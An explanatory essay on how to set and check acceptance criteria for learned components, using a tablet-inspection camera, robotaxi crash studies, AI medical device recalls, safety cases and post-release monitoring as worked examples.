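With 300 tablets, any change to the rule that lowers the risk to patients raises the risk to the manufacturer, and vice versa. A larger test can reduce both risks, and the rule determines who benefits more. Doubling both numbers, to 4 misses in 600, gives nearly all of the improvement to patients, while allowing 6 misses in 600 gives most of it to the manufacturer. Either way, the factory has to find another 300 defective tablets.

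The chance that an accepted camera is bad differs from the 6% because it also depends on how many of the cameras suppliers offer are bad. About 7% of the cameras that pass will be bad if half of those offered are bad, and 40% if nine in ten are.

### Results that settle nothing

Suppose the camera misses 3 of the 300 tablets. It has failed the test, but the factory hasn't shown that it is a bad camera. The measured miss rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which includes both the good rate and the bad one. To show that the true rate is above 2%, the factory would need at least 11 misses, which a camera with a true rate of exactly 2% would produce in about 4% of tests. A result of 3 to 10 misses doesn't establish whether the true rate is above or below 2%.

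Patel and Jung explicitly include this third, undecided outcome in their test of a car detector, and it was by far the most common result once they counted whole recordings. In safety work, the burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants to use the component, so an undecided result keeps the camera out of production just as a proven failure would. But a camera that has been shown to fail needs repair or replacement, while one with an undecided result may only need a larger test or a narrower intended use. Patel and Jung note that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses narrowing the use. If an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs, its developers must identify this limitation and report it to the people developing the larger system.

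The factory shouldn't repeat the test until the camera passes, because three attempts on fresh tablets raise the bad camera's chance of passing at least once from 6% to 17%.

### An absolute limit on risk

The example gave no reason for treating 2% as unacceptable. One way to justify such a figure is to set a limit on harm that applies regardless of what the component replaces. ISO 21448 allows for this by separating acceptance criteria from validation targets. As Patel and Jung summarise the standard, an acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and a validation target is a value that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion.

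In the earlier example of false emergency braking, the acceptance criterion was one injury per 100 million kilometres, which allowed one false braking per 500,000 kilometres. A suitable validation target would be 1.5 million kilometres of representative driving without a false braking, based on the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence.

An absolute limit is useful when there is nothing to compare the component with, and it prevents a component from being accepted just because it matches a poor predecessor. It also lets engineers divide a total risk among the parts of a system, as Pai did for the airport signs. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the number. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours came from rough estimates about Concorde, and it has lasted partly because people are used to it.

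A fixed limit can also block an improvement. If inspectors miss 8% of defective tablets and a camera misses 3%, a 2% limit rules out the camera, and patients continue to depend on the less accurate inspectors. If the inspectors miss only 1%, the same limit could allow a worse camera to replace them. A limit per tablet also doesn't limit total harm. If 1% of tablets are defective, a 2% miss rate lets through 2 defective tablets in every 10,000 made, which is 2,000 a year for a factory that makes 10 million tablets and 200,000 for one that makes a billion.

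### No worse than the process it replaces

The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S instead compares the model with the process it replaces. Under its "No decrease" clause, the acceptance criteria should be at least as high as that process's performance, so the manufacturer has to know how well the existing process performs. This rule is appealing because nobody has to justify a particular number. A factory that already sells tablets checked by people can hardly be asked to stop using human inspectors, so a camera that does at least as well seems to make nobody worse off.

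A system can perform better on average and still leave some people worse off. Suppose the test contains 200 tablets with faint scratches and 100 stamped with the wrong strength. The inspectors miss 30 of the scratched tablets and 2 of the wrongly stamped ones, or 10.7% overall. The camera misses 10 of each, or 6.7% overall, but that includes five times as many of the wrongly stamped tablets, which could poison someone.

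The draft allows each subgroup to have its own acceptance criteria and suggests defining subgroups by characteristics such as site, equipment, material, or defect type and severity. The test data should include every subgroup and cover common and rare variations. However, the "No decrease" clause does not state whether the model must match its predecessor in each subgroup or only overall, and only a subgroup requirement would protect patients from worse performance on serious defects.

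The comparison also needs more data than a test against a fixed limit, because both miss rates are uncertain. Suppose inspectors miss 18 of 300 defective tablets and the camera misses 12 of another 300. The difference is 2 percentage points, give or take about 3.5. Giving both the same 300 tablets helps, because tablets on which they agree don't affect the difference. Suppose both miss the same 9 tablets, the inspectors alone miss another 9, and the camera alone misses another 3. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the camera would still occur about 7% of the time.

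ISPE (2025) supports the principle but notes that introducing AI may change a process too much for a direct comparison. For example, the factory might photograph tablets before coating them, a stage where no inspector has ever worked. ISPE would apply the clause only to the procedure or tests that the model replaces.

Many factories have never measured their inspectors' performance. In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari notes that the clause requires a measured baseline for the people who do the job today, and that most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. A baseline measured in a special trial may also be too high, because inspectors tend to concentrate more when they know they are being watched. Careless inspectors make the criterion easy to meet, since a camera can miss 20% of defects and still pass if the inspectors miss that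 many too.

### Inspection machines and human inspectors

Makers of injectable medicines have long compared inspection machines with human inspectors. In the Knapp method, as Klimas describes it, inspectors examine the same containers repeatedly to establish how often they reject each one. In the usual version, the containers they reject at least 70% of the time form a "reject zone", and a machine qualifies if its average rejection rate across that zone is at least as high as the inspectors'.

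Each vial is inspected repeatedly because human inspectors are inconsistent. A single inspection could not distinguish a vial that inspectors always catch from one they caught by luck. But the criterion is still limited by what inspectors can see. If they notice a small glass splinter only 40% of the time, a vial containing one falls outside the reject zone, and the machine is not required to reject it.

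An average across the zone can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose inspectors reject three vials 70%, 80% and 99% of the time, an average of 83%. A machine that rejects the first two every time and the third half the time also averages 83%, so it qualifies, although it often misses the defect that inspectors almost always catch.

Klimas would extend this approach from visual inspection to other AI in medicines manufacturing, including models with varying output, which the draft annex excludes. Klimas cites two precedents for an "equivalent or better" standard: the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) framework for monitoring production in real time, and the US Pharmacopeia's rule that an alternative test must give results at least as good as the official one. A manufacturer would qualify a model on a set of difficult cases, much as it qualifies an operator, but would first define acceptable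 performance, including the maximum error rate. The criteria would include the miss rate for critical events, the false-reject rate, and performance for each class and severity of defect.

The comparison with a human operator is a good guide to managing a component that nobody can fully specify. It is a weaker reason to accept the same average miss rate, because a factory installs copies of one model. Suppose a new kind of defect appears, and any given inspector has a 5% chance of being unable to see it. With a different inspector on each of 20 lines, the defect will get through on about one line, and inspectors on the others will raise the alarm. With one model on all 20 lines, there is a 5% chance that the defect will get through on every line without raising an alarm. The expected number of lines that miss the defect is one in both cases, so an average miss rate cannot distinguish them.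 A manufacturer could reduce this risk by keeping a few human inspectors or adding a second model trained on different data.

A qualification exam also relies on people sharing abilities that the exam doesn't test. An inspector who recognises 50 sample defects will probably stop at a tablet with a hair stuck to it, even if the samples contained no hairs. A neural network with the same score cannot be assumed to do so. The set of difficult cases also needs replacing from time to time, because developers who see a model fail on it will train the next version to pass.

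### Robotaxis and human drivers

Self-driving taxis provide the largest comparison so far between a learned system and the people it replaces. The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), comes from Waymo itself and covers 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. It compares the cars with human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent.

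*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. The study is a preprint, submitted to a journal, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare, mainly because robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The team therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

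The answer was "yes" for 25 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024, "maybe" for 39 and "no" for 308. Together, the "yes" and "maybe" groups make 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

The result depends heavily on the team's judgement about which crashes to count. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, while counting only the 25 clear cases would give 0.5. But the conclusion would be hard to overturn, because the two rates would be equal only if the team had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes it left out.

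The comparison is much weaker for rare outcomes. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but only about 1.1 would be expected at the human rate, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same record. Waymo's rate of collisions with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher.

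More driving has since settled some of these questions. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 predicted by its human benchmark, and about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58. The rate of crashes with any injury was 82% lower than the benchmark.

One dispute is about how to calculate the crash rate of human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises police figures to account for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police figures for the whole urban area. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes, so the results differ less than the benchmarks do. Waymo's injury crash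 rate in San Francisco is 90% below the human rate by its own method and 76% below by Teoh and colleagues' method, though the two figures cover different periods.

Comparing crash rates can mislead if they are measured in different units. Waymo points out that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make it look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

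The other dispute is about which human drivers to compare with. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) argues that being safer than this average is better than nothing but too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues write that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't by itself make a robotaxi safe, though they consider both comparisons legitimate. Waymo replies that comparing with the average shows how its cars change the existing level of danger, and that a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo does compare its software with a model of an alert driver in simulated conflicts, where mileage doesn't matter.

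A stricter benchmark would erase the difference that Teoh and colleagues found only if it were about two thirds lower than the present one. Injury rates need more caution because 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car, which has no occupants to injure. Empty cars driving to their next customer also add traffic, which could offset some of the benefit.

These results cannot be applied to other companies, which do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it can include every company that reports crashes. However, a company with the same mix as human drivers could have ten times their crash rate or a tenth of it.

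Crash records are also not available in time to inform the decision to put the first cars on the road. Waymo uses them to check its earlier decisions. It bases its claim that a software release is "safe enough" on a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, which it prepares before the release. A comparative criterion for a new car therefore has to rely on data from simulation, test tracks and supervised driving.

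### Benefits weighed against harms

Medicine often accepts a device that makes many mistakes because patients would be worse off without it. Suppose a hospital has no specialist at night and considers software that checks head scans for bleeding. Of 10,000 scans, 100 show a bleed. The software finds 85 and raises 500 false alarms. Its 15% miss rate would fail most absolute limits, but without the software all 100 patients would wait until morning. If one early detection is worth more than about six unnecessary calls to a specialist (500/85), the software does more good than harm.

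This reasoning accounts for what happens to patients, which a miss rate alone does not, but it requires much more evidence. The 15 patients whose bleeds the software misses are no worse off only if doctors treat them as they did before. If staff take the absence of an alarm as reassurance, those patients may wait longer. A trial that follows patients can show whether this happens, but a study of accuracy on stored scans cannot. Neither kind of study can settle how many false alarms an early detection is worth. Someone has to decide that, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed.

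The US FDA weighs probable benefit against probable risk when it reviews the riskiest devices. Most AI devices instead go through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route is closer to the "no worse" standard and does not usually require a trial that follows patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Manufacturers had issued 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial.

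The study does not establish that trials would have prevented the recalls. Few AI devices have been through a trial, widely used devices give more opportunities to discover a fault, and a recall can concern a cable or a display instead of the model. Still, the early timing of the recalls suggests that ordinary use exposed problems that the evidence before authorisation had not revealed.

### A capability index

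Whatever the grounds for the criterion, the decision has to take account of the uncertainty in the test result. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose summarising this in one number. They adapt the capability index, which factories use to compare the variation in a product with its permitted tolerance. For an indicator that must stay above a limit,

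index = (mean − limit) / (mean − lower end of the confidence interval)

The interval comes from bootstrapping. A computer draws 1,000 samples from the test results, each as large as the original set and with repeats allowed, and records how much the indicator varies among them. An index below 1 is unacceptable, 1 is the minimum acceptable value, and anything above 2 is excellent.

The paper tests the method on two systems already in use. The first estimates the free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms from photographs. Its owners wanted at least 70% of its estimates to fall within a range set by an expert. It succeeded on 35 of 42 images, or 83%, with an interval from 71.4% to 92.9%, which gives an index of 1.12. (The paper prints the fraction for this index upside down, which would give 0.89, but reports the correct result.) The paper concludes that the company could consider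 deployment, with continued monitoring.

The second system detects credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98% of it. It caught 8,951 of 9,033 frauds, or 99.1%. The paper gives an interval from 98.55% to 99.67% and an index of 1.98. This interval is surprisingly wide, since the usual formula gives about 98.9% to 99.3% for 9,033 independent frauds, which would make the index about 5.6. The formula would give an interval as wide as the published one if there were only about 1,100 frauds.

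The index exceeds 1 exactly when the lower end of the interval is above the limit, so it adds nothing to the interval when deciding whether to accept a system. Its size is also easy to misread, because a high index can reflect a large test rather than a good system. In a factory, the index describes how much individual products vary, and measuring more of them doesn't systematically raise it. Here the denominator shrinks as the test grows. If the cargo system had been tested on 168 images and still been right on 83% of them, its index would have risen from 1.12 to about 2.2, or "excellent", although one estimate in six would still be wrong.

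Bootstrapping causes another problem for very reliable components. If the cargo system had been right on all 42 images, every bootstrap sample would also have been perfect. The interval would have had no width, and calculating the index would have required dividing by zero. The zero-failure bound gives a more sensible result, a true success rate above 93% with 95% confidence.

Albertini and colleagues presented the results to four practitioners, two of whom had led work on the systems in question. All four said they would adopt the method. One asked what the index added when performance was far from the limit, and another insisted that the index works only if a single metric captures everything that matters. The fraud system's index, for example, is unaffected by its 10,365 false alarms, which outnumbered the frauds it caught.

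### Who sets the criterion, and when

The companies using the software chose the limit for both systems in that study. The draft Annex 22 makes a specialist in the manufacturing process responsible for the acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer must approve before acceptance testing starts. Such specialists know which defects are dangerous, but they work for the company that loses money when a test rejects a good camera. The patients who would be harmed if a bad one were accepted have no part in the decision. Regulators could correct this imbalance by setting minimum performance values for the most serious errors, or by inspecting the reasons behind each manufacturer's choice. The draft relies on documents that an inspector can later examine.

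The EU's AI Act also sets no numerical threshold for performance. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test each system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance.

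Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Cars and aircraft largely fall outside these duties because the Act leaves them to their own legislation.

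Both the Act and the draft annex require the criterion to be set before the test. The tablet camera example shows why. With a limit of 2 misses in 300, a camera with a true miss rate of 2% passes 6% of the time. If the team sees the result first and can always find a reason to accept up to 5 misses, the same camera passes 44% of the time, and the report will still contain a criterion that the camera has met.

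Discarding difficult cases has the same effect as relaxing the limit. If the camera misses 3 tablets and the team discards the photograph of one as blurred, 2 misses remain and the camera passes. The draft therefore requires manufacturers to justify excluding any test data, and to investigate any deviation from the test plan or failure to meet the criteria. The plan must describe how to calculate each metric. Manufacturers must record when and how many times they used each set of test data, which would show if a camera passed only on its third attempt.

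Other clauses keep the test data away from the developers. If the test and training data come from a common pool, the manufacturer must separate them before training starts, restrict and log access to the test data, and keep no other copies of them. Staff who have seen the test data should not train the same model. If a company is too small for this, they may train it only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data.

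ISPE accepts the principle of independent test data but would delete most of these details because they may be very difficult to apply. Its concern about small companies is reasonable, and a rule about copies could conflict with ordinary backups. But an inspector cannot later tell from a miss rate whether the developers had seen the test tablets. The only evidence is the access log and the dated test plan, so deleting these requirements would make the reported miss rate much harder to trust.

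## When a learned component can be called validated

A tablet camera that meets its criterion, in a test with a dated plan and a clean access log, has passed that test. Whether the factory may also call the camera validated depends on what the word means, and people who assess learned components use it in at least four ways:

1. The component passed a test whose criterion somebody fixed in advance. Acceptance testing under the draft PIC/S annex ends in a verdict of this kind.
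2. Its failure probability is below a stated limit for a stated input distribution. Statisticians who study software reliability prefer this meaning, and a certification scheme from TÜV Austria is built on it.
3. An assessor has accepted a safety case that includes the performance indicators. This is the approach of UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars.
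4. The component holds a status that lapses unless its owner keeps monitoring and requalifying it, much as a pilot's licence does. Klimas would treat AI in medicines manufacturing this way.

All four usually give the same answer after a large test, as long as neither the model nor its surroundings change. They give different answers when either changes or when the test result was misleading.

### A test with a fixed criterion

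A passed test is easy to check because the plan, the test data and the result are on file, and an inspector can rerun the test on a static model with deterministic output. The verdict doesn't depend on how well the manufacturer argues, and the manufacturer can't relax the criterion after seeing the result.

But a component that has passed a test will always have passed it, whatever happens afterwards. If the factory replaces the lamps above the conveyor belt in June, the camera will still have passed in March. A pass also means little unless the reader knows how strict the criterion was and how many defective tablets the test contained. Van Calster and colleagues rejected this use of "validated" in the title of their paper, because the performance of medical prediction models varies so much between places and over time.

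The draft Annex 22 also sets requirements that apply after a model has passed its tests. The European Commission summarises the draft as requiring "continuous oversight of AI systems", which includes change control, performance monitoring and procedures for human review. In effect, a model must be validated in the first sense to enter service and in something close to the fourth sense to remain in service.

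### A bound on the failure probability

The second meaning is based on the failure probability, which Dong and colleagues also use in their templates for safety cases. A hospital can multiply this probability by its number of patients to estimate the number of errors. An upper limit on the probability also reflects the size of the test, which a pass result alone does not.

TÜV Austria has developed its scheme since 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz, and later with a software research centre in Hagenberg. The scheme requires a written definition of the domain with a sampling plan, minimum performance values, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, the minimum accuracy is 90%. A system that gets 94 of 100 samples right does not qualify, because a system with a true accuracy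 of 90% would do at least as well 11.7% of the time. A system that gets 188 of 200 right also scores 94%, but it qualifies because the probability is then 3.2%, below the usual 5% threshold.

The auditors look at more than the test. Their catalogue has 13 sections of functional requirements, from the definition of the task to monitoring and fallback procedures, along with requirements on security, ethics and data protection. In audits, they have found mistakes that could still leave a system with an excellent score, including test sets too small to support a conclusion, images from one video in both the training and test data, and the use of data only from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to train and test a system meant for the whole of Europe.

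According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the certificate "ensures" that a system meets high development standards, performs well for its intended use and is robust against risks such as bias and security threats. This claim is too strong, because the scheme's central test has an accepted probability of error. Elsewhere they describe the certificate more modestly, as a statement that the system conforms to their catalogue. The scheme is not accredited, and it does not replace the assessment that the EU's AI Act requires. They also recommend basing the strictness of the test on how much risk the developers are willing to accept, although in a hospital the patients bear most of that risk.

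The main objection to the second meaning is that a bound holds only for the stated input distribution. Suppose a share s of future inputs are of a kind that the test did not contain, and the rest are distributed as before. If b is the upper limit from the test, the failure probability can be as high as

s + (1 − s) × b

If b is 3% and a new scanner produces a fifth of the images, this comes to 22.4%. The true figure may be far lower, but the old test is not evidence that it is.

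### How a safety case uses test results

In a safety case, a test result is one piece of evidence among several. For example, a hospital might use software to check head scans for bleeding at night, before a doctor reads them in the morning. The top claim is that the software is acceptably safe for this use. That claim depends on others about the model's miss rate, the scanners, the speed of the alarm and what the staff do when there is no alarm. Herd and colleagues note that safety cases normally combine statistics for some components with qualitative reasoning about the rest, because complete statistical evidence for a whole system is rarely available.

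The York method, AMLAS, builds the part of the case that concerns the learned component, in six stages:

1. The developers take the safety requirements for the whole system and work out which of them the component must meet. Here it must raise an alarm for dangerous bleeds.
2. They translate this into something measurable, such as finding at least 95% of bleeds above a certain size on two named types of scanner.
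3. They specify and collect the data, including a separate set for the final test.
4. They train the model and test it internally.
5. They check every requirement on the separate data, with enough independence from the people who built the model.
6. They install the model, test the whole system, and monitor the assumptions behind the earlier stages.

Each stage ends with a written argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which applied the method to a pedestrian detector, counts 34 pieces of evidence from the process. The 95% result supports only the claim that the model meets one requirement on the test data. Another claim must connect the test set-up to the real scanners and computers. AMLAS identifies this claim but does not develop it. It also assumes that the requirements from the first stage are correct, which the safety case for the whole system must show.

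UL 4600 gives manufacturers more freedom. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that a draft of the standard required manufacturers to report at least the rates of missed objects and false detections as evidence of acceptable perception, but left other metrics open. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk "as defined by the *safety case*". Whoever writes the safety case therefore decides what counts as safe, so an assessor has to judge that definition as well as the evidence.

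### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 also requires manufacturers to keep checking the safety case after release, using safety performance indicators. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain that each indicator combines a metric with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim. For the claim that staff respond promptly to the head-scan software, the indicator might be the share of alarms that a doctor answers within 15 minutes, with a threshold of 98%.

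Lagging indicators count harm and near misses that have already happened, such as bleeds that doctors discover only in the morning. Leading indicators, such as a growing number of scans with low confidence scores, are meant to give earlier warning. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. It recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with what happens later, and recalibrating the indicators. If an indicator crosses its threshold, a car maker might lower its vehicles' speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, withdraw the whole fleet.

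For Ratiu and colleagues, a crossed threshold means that the claim is false, but a claim can also be false when its indicator stays within the threshold. For example, doctors might answer every alarm within five minutes and still dismiss half of them without looking at the scan. They therefore propose second-level indicators, one of which counts accidents that happened without any lower-level indicator crossing its threshold, because each such accident reveals a gap in the set of indicators.

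Crossing a threshold is less conclusive than Ratiu and colleagues suggest. If a car fails to detect 1 in 1,000 pedestrians on average, the most its safety case allows, it will still miss 2 or more in the next 1,000 encounters about 26% of the time. Thresholds on measured rates have to allow for chance, or engineers will get used to ignoring them.

### Doubt behind structure

A well-organised case can look stronger than it is, because a diagram of well-supported claims doesn't show how the doubts about them combine. Suppose a case needs all ten of its claims to be true, and the assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the assessor should be only 60% sure that all ten are true (0.95¹⁰). Depending on how the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

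A safety case can also obscure doubt by omitting a "side claim", which justifies the step from the evidence to the conclusion. One example is the claim that the test scans resemble next year's scans. The side claim is usually the most doubtful part of an argument about a learned component. In their templates for machine learning safety cases, written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) say that they often leave side claims out of their diagrams for brevity, although a real case would need them.

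Authors who want a particular answer are a more serious danger. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board, although the Nimrod had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Bloomfield and colleagues try to counter this by writing the reasons for doubt, which they call defeaters, into the case. Some defeaters are reasons to believe that a claim is false, such as a report of a missed bleed. Others only weaken the support for it, such as the discovery that the test contained no scans of children. Whoever writes the case must answer each defeater or carry the remaining doubt forward into their confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that how to calculate that confidence is still a research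 topic. In practice, assessors often just judge that a doubt no longer matters.

The objection is not a reason to prefer a bare miss rate to a safety case. Anyone who accepts a 5% miss rate as proof of safety also assumes, without writing it down, that the labels are right, the scans are representative and doctors respond to alarms. A safety case at least states its assumptions, so a critic can challenge them. But it protects patients only if the critic is independent and has the authority to reject the case.

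### What a change does to earlier evidence

The fourth meaning exists because models and their surroundings change. Klimas lists retraining, a new threshold, different input preparation, and new cameras or lighting as changes that manufacturers must control. Klimas also says that approval is not permanent and that there should be formal triggers for an investigation when performance drifts.

The draft Annex 22 contains similar rules. Before a manufacturer puts a model into use, it must place the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control. It must document every later change, including changes to the physical objects that the model examines. For each change, it must decide whether to retest the model and fully justify any decision not to. It must also be able to detect unauthorised changes, and regularly monitor the model's performance and whether the inputs still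 belong to the intended use. The draft sets no interval for this monitoring and leaves the metrics for drift to the manufacturer. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in their relation to the right answer, that makes earlier test results less informative.

Earlier evidence is still useful after some changes. Suppose the factory retrains its camera and runs both versions on the same 10,000 new tablets, while only the old one controls the air jet. AMLAS calls this a shadow deployment. If the two versions disagree on 30 tablets, exactly one version is right about each, because a tablet is either good or defective. The laboratory needs to examine only those 30 to learn how the number of errors has changed. If the new version is right on 22 and wrong on 8, it made 14 fewer errors than the old one.

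Until the laboratory examines the tablets, the factory knows only that the new version's error rate on them is at most 0.3 percentage points higher than the old version's. This gives patients little assurance, because about 100 of the 10,000 tablets are defective and all 30 disagreements could be defective tablets that the new version wrongly accepted. Its miss rate would then be 30 percentage points higher.

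When the inputs change but the model stays the same, the factory can't use this shortcut and has to label new inputs, because they are different cases from the old ones.

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can agree on some changes with the FDA beforehand, in what the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

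Such a plan fixes the criterion in advance for a series of models rather than just one. Makers can then correct known weaknesses quickly, but each retrained version is another chance to pass by luck and needs fresh test data.

The EU's AI Act leaves more of the decision to an outside body. Under Annex VII, a provider with an approved quality management system must tell its notified body, an organisation that governments have designated to assess products, about any intended change to that system or to the list of AI systems it covers. The notified body then decides whether a reassessment is necessary.

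### Monitoring when the right answers arrive late or never

If a component's validated status depends on monitoring, that status is only as reliable as the monitoring. The tablet factory can send samples to a laboratory and get the correct answers within days. But in breast screening, a missed cancer may not be found until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next appointment.

Suppose a screening programme sees 40 cancers a month, learns a year later which ones its software missed, and raises an alarm if the software missed 14 or more of the 160 cancers from any four-month period. With a miss rate of 5%, a given four-month period has a 3% chance of causing a false alarm. If the miss rate suddenly doubles to 10%, the first full four months have a 74% chance of triggering the alarm, but their results won't be complete until 16 months after the change. By then the software will have missed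 about 64 cancers, compared with 32 at the old rate.

Monitoring the inputs is faster because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It would detect that a new X-ray machine produces darker images, but the alarm may be false, because the software may read darker images just as well. Missing a real problem is more dangerous. Suppose a tablet factory's supplier changes the coating, so that a faint line that used to be a harmless mark is now the beginning of a crack. The photographs and the labels the camera gives them are the same as before. Only the correct answers have changed, and a monitor that checks only inputs and outputs cannot detect that.

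A car on the road seldom has correct labels to check its detections against. *Meets Expectations* (Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, 2026) describes how engineers can monitor a vehicle's camera without them. The engineers use a Bayesian network, which models how causes such as rain, a scratched lens and electronic noise affect the image and the chance of detecting a pedestrian. They calibrate it with simulations and labelled recordings. If the car detects fewer pedestrians than the network predicts for the current weather, the network estimates which cause is most likely. The weather matters because a lens might become scratched just as a rainy season ends, and the clearer air would hide the damage.

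The method uses later detections to work out what the camera should have detected earlier. If the car detects a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, the pedestrian was probably also there when the car was 20 metres away. The engineers can then check whether the camera detected the pedestrian at 20 metres, and repeat the check for thousands of other pedestrians.

The hindsight check leaves out any pedestrian whom the car never detects. Borth and colleagues suggest comparing the total number of detections with the number expected on that type of road, since chance effects average out over a large fleet. That could reveal a large loss of performance but would be unlikely to reveal a small one. If the camera begins to miss an extra 1% of pedestrians, it will detect about 990 where it would have detected 1,000, while ordinary variation is about 30 either way. Detecting the difference reliably would take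 about 60,000 expected pedestrians, even if the engineers knew exactly how many to expect. The hindsight check is therefore good at revealing late detections and damaged equipment but poor at revealing a kind of pedestrian that the model has never learned to recognise.

### Four hard cases

The table applies each meaning of "validated" to cases in which the meanings lead to different verdicts.

| Case | Passed a fixed test | Bounded failure probability | Accepted safety case | Maintained status |
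|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static model moved to a new hospital | Yes, on its record | No bound for the new patients | Not until somebody revises the case | Suspended until requalification |
| Retrained model with the same score but different errors | Yes, if it passes the same test | Yes, with the same bound | No, if the new errors are more dangerous | Suspended, then depends on the new test |
| Model that passed by luck | Yes | Claimed, but the claim is false | Yes, unless other evidence conflicts | Yes, until monitoring or requalification exposes it |
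| Language model that its supplier changes without notice | Yes, but only the old version | No bound for the new version | No, but nobody knows | Yes on paper, until somebody detects the change |

When the model moves to a new hospital, only the record of a passed test still supports calling it validated, and that verdict is wrong for patients. A safety case shows how much work the move requires. Evidence about the software carries over, but claims about scanners, patients and staff need new support. Conditions can also change at the original hospital. AMLAS gives the example of models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. Their predictions depend heavily on which patients the hospital admits, which changes with the number of free beds. Such a model could therefore need requalifying after a busy month, even in the hospital where its developers tested it.

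The company whose AI tool under-graded faults at a packaging site drew a similar conclusion. Bhandari reports in Pharmaceutical Online that the company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in its training data.

Suppose the old and retrained models are tested on the same 1,000 scans with bleeds. The old model misses 30 small bleeds that could safely wait until morning. The retrained model also misses 30, but 12 of them are large. A criterion or bound for the overall miss rate cannot distinguish the two models, but a safety case should, because it starts from the harm. AMLAS makes the same point with speed limits, since reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than reading it as 70. The factory or hospital can remove most of this disagreement between the fixed test and the safety case by setting a separate limit for each severity,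 which would make the retrained model fail the fixed test as well. A safety case would also have to consider that doctors may have learned to double-check the kinds of scan that the old model got wrong.

Luck is harder to deal with because it can't be seen in the result. Suppose a camera has a true miss rate of 1.5%, and the factory wants to show that the rate is below 1%. The camera has about a 1% chance of rejecting all 299 defective tablets in the test. If it does, the factory will correctly calculate an upper limit of 1%, even though the true rate is higher. An assessor might be suspicious if the camera had missed 30 of 2,000 defective tablets during development, but a test plan based only on the final result would leave this evidence out.

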